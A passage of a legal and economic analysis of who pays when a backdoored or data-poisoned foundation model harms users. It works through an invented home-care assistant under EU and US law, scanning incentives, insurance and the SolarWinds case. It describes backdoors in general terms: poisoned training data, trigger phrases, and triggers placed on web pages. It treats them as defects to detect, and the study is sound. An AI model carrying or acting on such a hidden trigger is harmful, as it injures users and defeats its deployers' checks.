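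If courts follow the German and English approach, the defence will rarely work for backdoors, however well the attacker hid them. The developer could argue that those cases differ because a cracked bottle is a fault in one item, whereas a backdoor is in every copy. That difference is real, but it seems odd for a company to escape liability because all its products were dangerous instead of only a few. The German and English reasoning seems more persuasive, although the Court of Justice would have the final word.

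The Directive refers to what was known when the product reached the market "or during the period" in which the manufacturer controlled it. The companies may argue that this wording lets them choose the earlier date. But Recital 52 mentions only the period of control, which suggests that the operator of a hosted model has to keep up with new detection methods.

This defence could protect the developer but not the deployer. Suppose the developer delivers weights in January 2027, and in February someone publishes a scanner that detects harmful medical advice. The deployer launches its assistant in March without using the scanner. If the developer no longer controls the weights, it may have the defence, but the deployer doesn't. The deployer would then have to compensate the user and couldn't recover the money from the developer under the Directive, because Article 14 allows recourse only against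 companies that are themselves liable.

If both companies prove the defence, the users receive nothing under the Directive for the €350,000 it would otherwise cover and would have to rely on contract or negligence.

The result can depend on where the user lives, because some states have excluded the defence. Under the 1985 directive, Finland and Luxembourg excluded it for all products, Spain for food and medicines, and France for products derived from the human body. Article 18 of the new directive lets states keep such rules if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026, so the list may change. A home-care assistant is neither a food nor a medicine, so under the old rules a user in Spain might lose a case that a user in Luxembourg would win.

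A state can also introduce a new exclusion if it covers only specific categories of product, serves the public interest and is no wider than necessary. The state must normally wait up to six months for the Commission's non-binding opinion. AI systems that give medical advice look like a suitable category, and a state could justify the exclusion on public health grounds.

### Blaming the attacker

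Under Article 13(1), neither company can reduce its liability to the user by blaming whoever planted the backdoor, even though that person is the real culprit, because liability doesn't fall when a third party's act contributes to the damage alongside the defect. Recital 55 gives the example of someone who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability, which covers an attacker who places a trigger on a web page for the assistant to read.

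Planting a backdoor differs slightly from exploiting one because it creates the defect. But under strict liability, the origin of a defect matters only if it supports one of the defences in Article 11, and none of them covers sabotage as such. The closest is Article 11(1)(a), which applies to a manufacturer that never put the product on the market. It would protect a developer if a thief stole an unreleased model, added a backdoor and published it, but not if the developer released a poisoned model itself. If the attacker is found, the companies can try to recover their money under national law.

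The user's carelessness can reduce her compensation. She isn't careless if she types an ordinary phrase that happens to be a trigger, but she might be if she ignored an update that would have removed the backdoor, or took 40 tablets when the label said two. If a court put 20% of the blame on her, she would receive €240,000 of her €300,000.

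## Negligence and product liability claims in the United States

The United States has no equivalent of the Directive, so if the home-care company had sold its assistant there instead of in Europe, an injured user would have to rely on her state's tort law. Even without a contract, she could sue the developer for negligence, product liability or both.

### Duty and reasonable testing

A negligence claimant must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused her harm. Duty should be the easiest of these for an injured user to prove. As van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, everyone must take reasonable care not to harm other people or their property, and a company owes this duty to anyone its activities foreseeably put at risk.

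The closest ruling on an AI developer's duty is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to chatbots on the Character.AI app, died by suicide. The court held that, if her allegations were true, the defendants owed a duty because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that they could control. Control may be harder to show for open weights because the publisher can't withdraw them, but a court would probably focus on the publisher's decision to release them, which it did control.

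No court appears to have decided how much testing for backdoors is reasonable. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, so a developer that skipped checks its competitors run would have difficulty defending itself. But matching competitors isn't always enough. In The T.J. Hooper (1932), tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. A federal appeals court held the tugs' owner liable, even though few tug owners supplied radios at the time.

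If the developer took precautions such as screening its data and scanning the finished weights, it was probably not negligent toward the injured user, even though those precautions missed the backdoor.

The duty can also continue after release. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, cites a rule in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an American Law Institute summary of the law that many courts consult. Under that rule, a seller may have to warn people after the sale if it knows or reasonably should know of a substantial risk. A developer that finds the backdoor after delivering the weights therefore risks liability if it doesn't give a warning.

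### Causation and the attacker's crime

If the developer never screened its data, but the best available screening would also have missed the poisoned documents, the lack of screening didn't cause the injury. The negligence claim therefore fails, even though the developer was careless. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) predicts that causation will also decide recent negligence claims over chatbots, and that the results will depend heavily on the facts.

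The developer will also blame whoever planted the backdoor. A crime by someone else can be an intervening cause, which frees a careless defendant from liability. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, the modern trend is to allow this defense only if the defendant couldn't have foreseen the crime. Researchers have warned about poisoned training data for years, so a developer would struggle to argue that such an attack was unforeseeable. The outcome is uncertain, though, because some courts have protected gun makers from liability even for misuse they could foresee.

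In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that the crime wasn't foreseeable because it couldn't have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument fits a backdoor less well. An outsider who poisons training data does so before the developer releases the model, so if an ordinary phrase later triggers the backdoor, no crime occurs between the release and the injury. The developer has a better argument if the trigger is a string that an attacker has to place on a web page, because that is a second crime committed after the release.

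Two other defences look weak. A developer might argue that the attacker wrote the harmful content and invoke Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for content that other people provide. But courts have rejected Section 230 as a defence for chatbots, Stan (2026) reports in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*. California has also passed a law that stops defendants from blaming the AI's autonomy, Ramakrishnan notes.

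### Should negligence be the main rule?

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence should be the main basis of liability for foundation models. Product liability normally requires a commercial sale or distribution, so it would not cover harm from stolen weights, from models a developer uses only internally, or from many open-weight releases. Negligence can cover all three. It also lets a court consider a model's benefits to people other than the developer and its customers. Under a stricter rule, a developer would pay for the harm its model caused but could not charge for all the benefits, so it might hold back useful capabilities.

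Ramakrishnan accepts that proving carelessness can be expensive and uncertain for a victim, and proposes a "behavioral malfunction doctrine" to help. If a model clearly malfunctioned, a jury could find the developer negligent without further evidence of carelessness. Courts might define a malfunction as behaviour that would be a crime or intentional tort if a person did it, that violates clear safety expectations, or that goes against the developer's own specific intentions. A backdoor planted by an outsider fits the last description almost by definition. A stronger version of the doctrine would require the developer to prove that it had been careful.

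The strongest argument for strict liability is the case of a developer that was careful but still released a poisoned model. Even under Ramakrishnan's proposal, the jury should find for that developer. If the deployer was also careful, the injured user bears the whole €300,000 loss.

Sharkey sets out the traditional reasons for making a manufacturer pay anyway. It can test its products better than its customers can, and it can spread the cost through insurance or slightly higher prices. Victims also find it hard to prove what went wrong inside a factory. These reasons apply well to a developer with thousands of paying customers, though one backdoor could harm many of them at once. Sharkey adds that product liability has adapted before to new technologies such as cars and mass-produced goods.

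Ramakrishnan's point about coverage is weak in the worked example, because the developer licensed its model commercially. The concern about lost benefits is more serious, since strict liability raises the cost of releasing any model. But removing a backdoor takes away nothing that honest users want. Strict liability seems the better rule when a backdoor has physically injured someone.

Courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI developers by treating AI development as an abnormally dangerous activity, like storing explosives. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that courts hesitate to add to the list of such activities and typically don't apply this form of strict liability to a manufacturer after it has sold the dangerous object.

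### Is a model a product?

The defendants in Garcia argued that Character.AI was a service. The court treated the app as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from its defects, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not to the extent that they arose from ideas or expressions within the app. The defendants also argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, but the court was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech.

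This distinction could separate the home-care assistant's two failures. Deleting files is something the software does, and it expresses no idea. The dangerous dose is harder to classify because it reached the user as words. In Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), two people relied on a mushroom guide, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the book's contents were not a product. But it distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, and suggested that software that fails to do its job might also be a product. The injured user would argue that a hidden mechanism in the weights is a software defect, whatever form its output takes.

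Sharkey would avoid the distinction by asking whether the item exposes society to grave and widespread harm. A foundation model used in thousands of products would probably meet that standard.

Garcia also matters to developers that only supply a model. The plaintiff alleged that Character.AI's model was first built at Google and that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app. The court let her sue Google as a component maker. Under the Florida rule it applied, a supplier is liable if its component was defective and caused the harm, or if it took a substantial part in integrating the component and the integration made the product defective. A backdoored model fits the first ground, so the injured user wouldn't have to show that the developer helped design the assistant.

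Google disputed the ruling, saying it had not created, designed or managed the app or any component of it, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. The court ruled only on which claims could proceed, so it never had to resolve that dispute. In July 2025 the court refused to certify an early appeal, the National Law Review reports. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle the case and four related ones.

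Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes Garcia as extending to AI an approach that some courts already take to social media, in which they examine how a system works and how its maker designed it. No later ruling seems to go further. On 13 April 2026, a federal judge in California declined to pause a strict liability and negligence suit over ChatGPT while a similar state case went ahead, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). That decision was about timing and did not settle whether ChatGPT is a product.

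Other courts have been more cautious. In Bogard v. TikTok (2025), a federal magistrate judge dismissed product claims against TikTok and YouTube because the parents who sued had not clearly identified the product or the design defect, according to the law firm Dechert. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features, but the court did not extend product liability to their platforms, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*.

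A November lawsuit against five frontier AI companies probably won't settle the matter either. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks a court order under California's unfair competition law rather than damages for a defective product.

### Manufacturing defect or design defect?

A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, as a bottle with a hairline crack does. The manufacturer is liable for the harm this causes, no matter how careful it was. A design defect is a danger in the intended design itself. Sharkey explains that most courts weigh the risks of a design against its benefits, and that the Restatement (Third) also requires the victim to identify a reasonable alternative design. If the developer screened its data carefully, the case could depend on whether the court treats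 the backdoor as a manufacturing defect or a design defect.

The developer would call a backdoor a design defect, because every copy of the model contains it and the training process ran as planned. Ramakrishnan also thinks "manufacturing defect" is probably the wrong label for a foundation model's egregious flaws. That seems right for flaws that follow from the developer's own choices. But poisoned documents are more like a contaminant in a food factory. If a saboteur poisons the sugar that goes into every jar of jam, the recipe still doesn't include poison. The developer's published description of how the model should behave could help show what the developer intended.

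No court appears to have chosen a label for a backdoor, and the answer may vary with who planted it.

| Who planted it | More likely label | Original developer's position |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider who poisoned the data | Manufacturing defect, but open to dispute | Strictly liable if the court accepts the label |
| A rogue employee | Manufacturing defect, because the developer never approved the change | Probably strictly liable |
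| The developer | Design defect, because it intended the behaviour | Liable, since a secret harmful trigger has no benefit to weigh |
| Someone downstream | Depends on what that person sold | Usually not liable, because its model was clean at delivery |

Sharkey suggests that a developer may sometimes be liable for dangers that other people add. In Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries (2019), the US Supreme Court held that equipment makers could have a duty to warn about asbestos parts that others had added. But that was a maritime case about equipment that needed the added parts, and a foundation model doesn't need a backdoor to work.

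The injured user could still win if a court treated the backdoor as a design defect. The same model without the backdoor is an obvious alternative design, and in the experiment by Hu and colleagues the clean models were about as capable as the poisoned ones. The parties would argue about whether the developer could reasonably have produced the clean version without knowing what to look for, much as they would in a negligence claim.

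California law is more favorable to victims. Under Barker v. Lull Engineering (1978), a victim can win by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. She can also win by showing that the design caused her injury, unless the manufacturer proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

### The economic loss rule

Under the economic loss rule, a claimant generally can't recover pure economic loss through negligence or product liability. The leading case is East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval (1986), about faulty turbines in four supertankers. The turbines damaged only themselves, and the companies that had chartered the ships claimed for repairs and lost income. The US Supreme Court rejected the claims, reasoning that commercial parties can deal with this risk through warranties and prices, and that tort liability for every lost profit would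 have no clear limit. The case was decided under maritime law, but most states have a similar rule for products.

The deployer's €2,000,000 recall is this kind of loss. Courts generally treat a finished product as a single item, so damage that one component does to the rest doesn't count as damage to other property. This weakens any argument that the bad model damaged a separate product, the deployer's assistant. The deployer is left with a claim under its licence contract, subject to the €150,000 cap.

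The economic loss rule usually applies to the care agency too, even though it had no chance to negotiate with the developer. In the Southern California Gas Leak Cases (2019), local businesses lost customers when thousands of residents moved away from a leaking storage facility. The California Supreme Court held that the businesses could not recover their purely economic losses in negligence. Courts make exceptions for some special relationships, but a developer that sells the same model to everyone has no obvious special relationship with one care agency.

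Ramakrishnan would extend the duty of care to economic loss when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. That could help a user whose assistant sent €5,000 to a stranger, but probably not the care agency, which lost business because the service was down.

Fraud is the deployer's best way around the economic loss rule. In Robinson Helicopter v. Dana (2004), a supplier had falsely certified that its clutches met the required specification. The helicopter maker had to replace them, although nobody had been hurt. The California Supreme Court held that the rule did not bar the maker's fraud claim, and the maker recovered about $1.5 million in compensation. A deployer could make a similar claim if the developer falsely certified that it had scanned the model. The developer has not committed fraud if an outsider poisoned the data and the developer told the truth about its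 checks.

### The four losses, and whether a scan would help

The table covers claims against the developer, assuming that it committed no fraud.

| Loss | Negligence | Product liability |
|---|---|---|
| Injured user, €300,000 | Recoverable if reasonable checks would have prevented the injury | Recoverable without proof of carelessness if the model is a product with a manufacturing defect |
| Destroyed private files, €50,000 | The same, if the court treats data as property | The same, if the court treats data as property |
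| Care agency's lost profit, €400,000 | Generally nothing | Generally nothing |
| Deployer's recall and clean-up, €2,000,000 | Generally nothing | Generally nothing |

It is uncertain whether files count as property. In America Online v. St. Paul Mercury (2003), a federal appeals court held that data were not tangible property under an insurance policy. A developer could ask a court to take the same view in a tort case.

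These claims cover at most €350,000 of the €2,750,000, the same as under the Directive. An American victim is less sure of getting it, because she may have to prove carelessness and because some states make each defendant pay only its own share of the fault. Those states may also let the jury assign a share to the attacker. If the jury assigned 40% to an attacker nobody could find, the injured user would collect €180,000 of her €300,000.

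She can also sue the deployer. A deployer that ran Microsoft's scanner on the weights and got a clean result has better evidence of care than one that never ran it. But the scanner would probably have missed the dosage backdoor, so failing to run it probably didn't cause the injury. She would do better to argue that either deployer should have checked doses against the user's prescription, which would have caught the error whatever its origin.

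The scan would matter more if a fixed phrase triggered the backdoor. A scanner that worked as well on the licensed model as it did in Microsoft's test would more likely than not have found the phrase, so a deployer that skipped the scan could be liable in negligence.

Strict product liability does not depend on whether the deployer scanned the model for backdoors, because the deployer sold an assistant with a defective component either way. A deployer is in the worst position if its scan found a working trigger and it launched the assistant anyway. A jury could then award punitive damages on top of compensation.

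## Whether these rules reward looking for backdoors

A developer that expects to pay for the harm a backdoor causes has a financial reason to look for one before release. In the worked example, the developer can check more than anyone else, but under typical contracts and the Directive it bears less than a fifth of the loss. Whether that share is enough to make checking worthwhile for the developer depends on what a check costs and how much it lowers the risk.

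### What a check is worth, and to whom

A company that considers only its own costs pays for a check when

cost of the check < (its share of the loss) × (the fall in probability) × (the total loss)

This is a version of the standard test in the economics of accidents. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell 2002) gives the example of an accident that causes a loss of 100 and happens 15% of the time if nobody takes care. Moderate care costs 3 and cuts the probability to 10%, which saves 5 on average. High care costs another 3 and cuts it to 8%, which saves only 2 more, so moderate care is best for society. An injurer that must pay for the whole loss will also choose moderate care. If it had to pay only 18% of the loss, moderate care would save it 0.9, so it would not spend the 3.

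The developer in the worked example is in roughly that position. Suppose it licenses the same model to 200 deployers like the home-care company, so a backdoor that fires at all of them would cost €550 million. Suppose also that the chance of such a backdoor is 0.5% and that a check before release finds 60% of them. The check then lowers the probability by 0.3 percentage points, which reduces the expected loss across all parties by €1.65 million. These figures, like the rest of the example, are invented.

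The next table shows each party's share of that value, assuming that the users recover their full €350,000 from the developer under the Directive, that each deployer recovers the €150,000 cap towards the cost of its recall, and that finding a backdoor prevents the loss.

| Who bears the loss | Loss per deployer | Loss across 200 deployers | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, under the Directive | €350,000 | €70 million | €210,000 |
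| Developer, under its contracts | €150,000 | €30 million | €90,000 |
| Deployers | €1,850,000 | €370 million | €1,110,000 (€5,550 each) |
| Care agencies | €400,000 | €80 million | €240,000 (€1,200 each) |
| Total | €2,750,000 | €550 million | €1,650,000 |

If the check cost €1 million, it would be worth running, but no single company would pay for it, because the developer would pay at most €300,000 and each deployer at most €5,550. If the check cost €5,000 and the deployers had the weights, all 200 might buy it. They would then spend €1 million scanning identical files and find no more than one scan would. Deployers with hosted access couldn't run the check.

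A single scan of the weights is probably cheap enough for the developer to run anyway. The gap matters more for expensive work, such as screening trillions of words of training data or building tests for a particular kind of harm.

### Changing the assumptions

| What changes | Value to everyone | Value to the developer | Developer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | €1,650,000 | €300,000 | 18% |
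| The development-risk defence succeeds | €1,650,000 | €90,000 | 5% |
| Deployers indemnify the developer against users' claims | €1,650,000 | €90,000 | 5% |
| The developer broke no contractual promise | €1,650,000 | €210,000 | 13% |
| Each deployer's product injures ten users, not one | €3,270,000 | €1,920,000 | 59% |
| Only the recall and the lost profit occur, as with a coding assistant | €1,440,000 | €90,000 | 6% |
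| The backdoor targets a single deployer | €8,250 | €1,500 | 18% |
| The chance of a backdoor is 0.05% | €165,000 | €30,000 | 18% |

The chance of a backdoor affects the incentive to look for one as much as any legal rule does, and nobody has a good estimate of that chance. The law influences this incentive most when a backdoor would injure many people, because the Directive then puts most of the loss on the developer. It has little influence when the damage is purely economic.

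The figure for the development-risk defence probably understates the value of existing checks. A developer can't safely rely on the defence for backdoors that a published check would find, and this check removes only those. The value would fall to €90,000 only if courts treated the check as too experimental to count against the defence.

The defence does more to discourage research into better checks. Suppose a new method would find a further 20% of backdoors. That would be worth €550,000 to everyone combined and €100,000 to a developer without the defence. It would be worth only €30,000 to a developer that could use the defence for any backdoor the published methods miss. Publishing the new method would also weaken that developer's defence for later models.

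### Whether a developer can charge for safety

A safer model reduces the developer's liability, and the developer may also be able to charge more for it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to one language model to several competing firms. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety, then bargains with each firm over the fee for access. Each firm can add its own safety training before the firms compete for customers.

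Accidents add to a firm's production costs by the amount

b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here *n* is the number of safety-training examples the provider uses and *k* is the number the firm adds. The size of the safety penalty is *b*, and β measures how quickly training reduces it. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's general examples carry over to the firm's task. If ρ is one half, 10,000 of the provider's examples are worth 100 of the firm's.

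In this model, even a provider with no liability invests something in safety, because firms will pay more for a safer product. But it keeps only part of the gain. If the firms pay by subscription and also invest in safety themselves, Tsoy's formulas imply that the provider invests φ^(1/(1−ρ)) times the level that would maximise the industry's profit, where φ is the provider's bargaining power. If φ and ρ are both one half, the provider invests a quarter of that level.

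Tsoy calls this a collective-action problem. The firms would jointly pay for more safety, but negotiating fees separately doesn't produce that payment. In the worked example, the 200 deployers would together pay up to €1.11 million for a check they trusted. With the developer's €300,000, that would more than cover a €1 million check, but each deployer would rather let the other 199 pay.

An appendix to the paper shows that if a regulator only shifts existing liability between the provider and the firms, safety investment stays the same, because the provider recovers its share of the liability through higher fees. If that were true of backdoors, the €150,000 cap would affect the licence price but not the amount of testing.

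That probably isn't true of backdoors. In Tsoy's model, the firms know how much the provider has invested before they agree on a fee, whereas a real deployer can't see how carefully a developer screened its data. The deployer has little reason to pay extra for precautions it can't verify, but liability gives it some reason to believe the developer took them. Tsoy also limits the analysis to lower-impact errors that shrink steadily with more training, but standard safety training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor.

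*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) uses a similar model and finds that weak safety rules can reduce safety if they apply only to the specialists who adapt an AI model. Suitable standards for both the specialists and the AI model's creator improve safety and performance. Tsoy finds no such effect and attributes the difference partly to the earlier paper's simpler treatment of costs and competition. In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard at either level never lowers total safety investment, though a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market.

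A more basic argument for giving the developer a larger share rests on who can prevent the harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the usual economic principle that liability should fall on whoever can reduce the harm most cheaply. If several parties can reduce it, exempting one of them from liability encourages that party to do too little. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, adds that the company operating an AI system can prevent less harm as the system becomes more autonomous and the developer's knowledge advantage grows. This suggests that developers should bear more of the liability.

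Both points fit a backdoor in a hosted model well. They don't justify relieving the deployer entirely, since the home-care company could still compare every recommended dose with the user's prescription.

### When it is cheaper not to know

Several rules in earlier sections apply only if the developer knew about the backdoor. They include the American Law Institute's proposed warranty, claims for concealment, and contract terms limited to what the developer knows. A developer can reduce its exposure to all of them by not looking for backdoors.

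Suppose that replacing a poisoned model costs the developer €10 million. The check has a 0.3% chance of finding a backdoor, so it adds an expected replacement cost of €30,000. If the developer were liable only for backdoors it knew about, testing would add that cost without reducing its liability, and the developer would lose money on average by running the check. Under the original assumptions, the check is still worth €270,000 to the developer after subtracting the replacement cost.

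False alarms make testing less attractive under either rule. If the check also wrongly flagged 3% of clean models and the developer replaced each one, the developer would expect to waste about €300,000 on these replacements, more than it gains from the check. The check would still be worth more than €1.3 million to all parties combined, before subtracting its cost.

Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, studied this problem for accidents in general. As Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014) explain in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, Shavell found that strict liability gives a company the right incentive to learn about the danger it creates, because the company pays for the harm whether or not it knew. Under negligence, a developer has a reason to test only if the court asks whether it should have found out more,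 as well as whether it acted carefully given what it knew.

Negligence can even make the incentive too strong, according to related work that Bajtelsmit and Thistle describe, because a company that meets the required standard escapes all liability. In the worked example, users lose €70 million across all 200 deployers. Suppose a US court made a developer that had skipped the check pay for any backdoor, including those the check would have missed. Running the check would then save the developer €350,000 but prevent only €210,000 of the users' expected losses. Applying the causation rule correctly would remove the excess. Neither approach would reward the developer for doing better than the court required.

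A duty to disclose known dangers gives companies another reason not to test. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, model companies that can pay to discover how dangerous their products are. If disclosure is voluntary, a company can publish good results and keep quiet about bad ones. Silence makes customers suspicious, but they can't tell whether the company found something bad or never tested. If disclosure is compulsory, the company must publish bad results too, so testing is worth less to it and it tests less.

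In this invented example, a company gains more than four times as much from testing when disclosure is voluntary as when it is compulsory. Suppose customers value a product at anything from €0 to €10, spread evenly, and each unit costs €2 to make. The expected harm per unit is either €0 or €4, with equal probability, and the company isn't liable for it. If disclosure is compulsory, testing raises the company's expected profit from €0.90 to €1.00 per potential customer. If disclosure is voluntary and half of all companies test, customers expect a harm of about €2.67 from a company that says nothing, and testing raises expected profit from €0.71 to €1.16.

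Voluntary disclosure leads to more testing, but customers never hear the bad results, so it isn't necessarily better. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either voluntary or mandatory disclosure can be better for society when companies have no liability or are liable only for negligence. Under strict liability, the two rules have the same effect because companies compensate customers for any harm, so customers don't need the information.

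That last result doesn't fully apply to backdoors, because the Directive compensates only some of the losses. A deployer facing a €2 million recall still needs to know what the developer found. But the theory suggests that a duty to disclose known backdoors works best when the developer is also liable for backdoors it didn't find.

Of these rules, the French guarantee against hidden defects comes closest to rewarding a developer for looking for backdoors. It presumes that a professional seller knew of the defect, so a developer gains nothing by staying ignorant. If the guarantee applied to the licence and the developer had to cover each deployer's recall and everything the deployer paid to others, the developer could bear the whole €550 million loss. The check would then be worth the full €1.65 million to the developer.

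In *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) make a similar case for using liability as the main way to regulate AI. They argue that it pushes companies to know what data a model was trained on and how to retrain it if something goes wrong. They are sceptical about relying on people to review a sample of outputs, because a rare but serious failure may not appear in the sample. This is a serious weakness when looking for backdoors. However, their argument requires a rule that holds developers liable even if they know nothing about their data, because a rule based on knowledge would encourage developers to stay ignorant.

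Courts could also soften the effect of disclosure. *Product liability should reward firm transparency* (Artigot, Ganuza and colleagues, 2016) proposes that the standard a company must meet should depend partly on how open it is about safety. A developer that published its screening methods and failed results might then face a more lenient standard than one that published nothing. The court would have to check that the published tests could detect a backdoor.

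### The chance of ever having to pay

The calculations above also assume that every victim with a valid claim makes it and collects. If the developer had to pay only 30% of its theoretical liability, the check would be worth €90,000 to it instead of €300,000.

Some losses are too small to sue over. In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, Haykel (2025) describes how OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission. A backdoor that took a similar sum from a million people would do a lot of damage, but few of them would sue. Haykel also notes that the makers of self-driving cars avoided liability in most US cases until August 2025, when a jury found Tesla partly liable for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot system.

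A backdoor is easiest to trace when it does the most visible damage. If 200 products fail in the same week, investigators will soon look at the model they share. A backdoor aimed at one company may look like an ordinary mistake, and the developer may never hear about it. An injured user can still win under the Directive without proving that there was a backdoor, but a deployer that wants to recover its recall costs usually needs to know what went wrong.

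Economists often suggest increasing damages to offset the cases in which nobody pays. If the chance of payment is 30%, a court would have to multiply damages by about 3.3. The Directive provides only compensation, and US courts generally reserve punitive damages for much worse conduct than missing a backdoor.

A developer also can't pay more than it has. Shavell calls this the judgment-proof problem. If the developer's assets came to €20 million, it could lose no more than that, and the check would be worth only €60,000 to it. A small laboratory could therefore have a much weaker incentive to look for backdoors than a large one selling an equally dangerous model. Under the Directive, the injured user could still collect from a solvent deployer.

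An anonymous publisher of open weights would bear none of the loss. The deployer would bear its own recall costs and the users' claims, €2.35 million in total, so a check would be worth €7,050 to it, compared with €5,550 for a licensed model. Each deployer therefore has a slightly stronger incentive to check, but nobody upstream has any. However, anyone can scan public weights and publish the result for every other user, and a platform that hosts many models could do this more cheaply than 200 separate deployers.

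### Evidence from ordinary software

There is little direct evidence that liability makes companies test more. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) found little evidence of whether or how European liability rules had changed companies' behaviour. Researchers have studied software security mainly with economic models.

*Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security* (August and Tunca, 2011) compares three policies: making the vendor pay for users' losses, making it pay the cost of installing fixes, and setting a minimum standard for security investment. The results depend on how common zero-day attacks are, meaning attacks that exploit a flaw before the vendor can release a fix. If they are rare, liability for losses can increase both security investment and social welfare, but a government standard can be better still. If they are common, liability for losses doesn't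 work well, and sharing the cost of fixes is the most effective policy, provided that fixes aren't too expensive.

A hidden backdoor usually does its first damage before anyone knows it exists, so it resembles a zero-day attack. That would count against liability for losses. August's shorter account of the same research, *A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies*, explains that even when liability makes a vendor invest more, the vendor also tends to raise its price to reduce the number of users and therefore its own exposure. Society loses the benefit of the use that the higher price prevents.

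The objection seems weaker for the home-care assistant. At a 0.5% chance of a backdoor, the developer's expected liability is €2,500 per deployer, less than 2% of the annual fee, so the developer wouldn't need to raise its price much. The model behind the objection also depends on users who leave their software unpatched and endanger others, but the developer of a hosted AI model can replace it for everybody at once.

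Suppliers may respond to larger liabilities by leaving a market. Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, studied what happened after US suppliers of plastics for medical implants faced a sudden rise in liability risk. Patenting in implants fell sharply, although the suppliers' own patenting in plastics showed no significant change. The study didn't measure safety testing, so it doesn't show whether the remaining products were safer. But it suggests that a developer facing heavy liability might refuse to license its model for medical uses instead of testing it more.

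### Who paid for SolarWinds

In the SolarWinds attack, a backdoor reached customers through a trusted supplier. In 2020, attackers whom the US government identified as Russian intelligence hid a backdoor in updates to SolarWinds' Orion network-management software. About 18,000 customers installed those updates. The attackers then broke into roughly 100 companies and nine federal agencies.

Customers largely paid for their own investigations and repairs, and no court appears to have ordered SolarWinds to reimburse them. But the company's share price fell by about 40% within days, and it settled a shareholder lawsuit for $26 million, which it expected its insurers to pay. The US Securities and Exchange Commission sued the company in 2023 over its statements about security, but a judge dismissed most of the case in 2024 and the regulator dropped the rest in November 2025.

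The regulator collected more from companies affected by the attack than from the supplier. Unisys, Avaya, Check Point and Mimecast paid nearly $7 million in total after the regulator accused them of playing down what had happened to them.

Liability doesn't seem to have led to the backdoor's discovery either. FireEye, a security company that used Orion, found it while investigating a breach of its own network. Fewer than 1% of the customers that installed the update suffered a further attack, so most would have had little financial reason to inspect it. A deployer that doesn't consider itself a target may likewise see little reason to inspect a foundation model.

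### What insurers do

Insurance can either remove the incentive to test or strengthen it, depending largely on whether the insurer can observe what the company does. *On Liability and Insurance* (Shavell, 1982) analyzes liability both when the insurer can observe this and when it cannot.

Suppose the developer insures its full €100 million exposure at a premium equal to the expected loss. Without a check, the premium is €500,000. After a clean check, the remaining chance of a backdoor is about 0.2%, so a fair premium would be about €200,000. The developer would keep the €300,000 incentive to test that it had without insurance if the insurer asked for the result and lowered the premium accordingly, but would lose it if the insurer charged €500,000 either way.

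Testing before buying insurance can put a company at a disadvantage. Bajtelsmit and Thistle point out that a company that learns it is a high risk will pay more for cover, while one that doesn't know can insure at the average price. If companies dislike risk enough, they may prefer not to find out. They also cite research showing that doctors rarely pay malpractice claims out of their own pockets, and that outside directors of companies paid personally in only 13 cases in 25 years.

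Insurers can raise premiums after a claim, but this does little to restore developers' incentive to look for backdoors, because a careless developer has no claims until the trigger fires. It works for car accidents because they happen often enough to reveal careless drivers.

Some insurers have started to exclude AI losses from ordinary business policies. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, has offered optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion, for any actual or alleged use of AI, in management and professional liability policies. A home-care company with an AI exclusion in its general policy might have no cover for the dangerous dose. Standard US general liability policies also exclude the cost of recalling a product, so the company would need separate cover for the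 recall, its largest loss, even without an AI exclusion.

Insurers have good reason to worry about a shared model, because a single backdoor could bring 200 claims at once if one insurer covered all 200 deployers. Selling more policies to users of the same model would only increase the insurer's possible losses.

Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI and examine the system first. Munich Re and Armilla assess the model's performance, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company links its cover to a standard called AIUC-1, which requires independent testing. These checks should encourage better testing generally, but they seem to concentrate on wrong answers, jailbreaks and data leaks, and a model with a dormant backdoor would probably pass them. An insurer that wanted to reward the search for backdoors would have to ask for scans of the weights or records of data screening.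 A deployer with hosted access could get those only from the developer.

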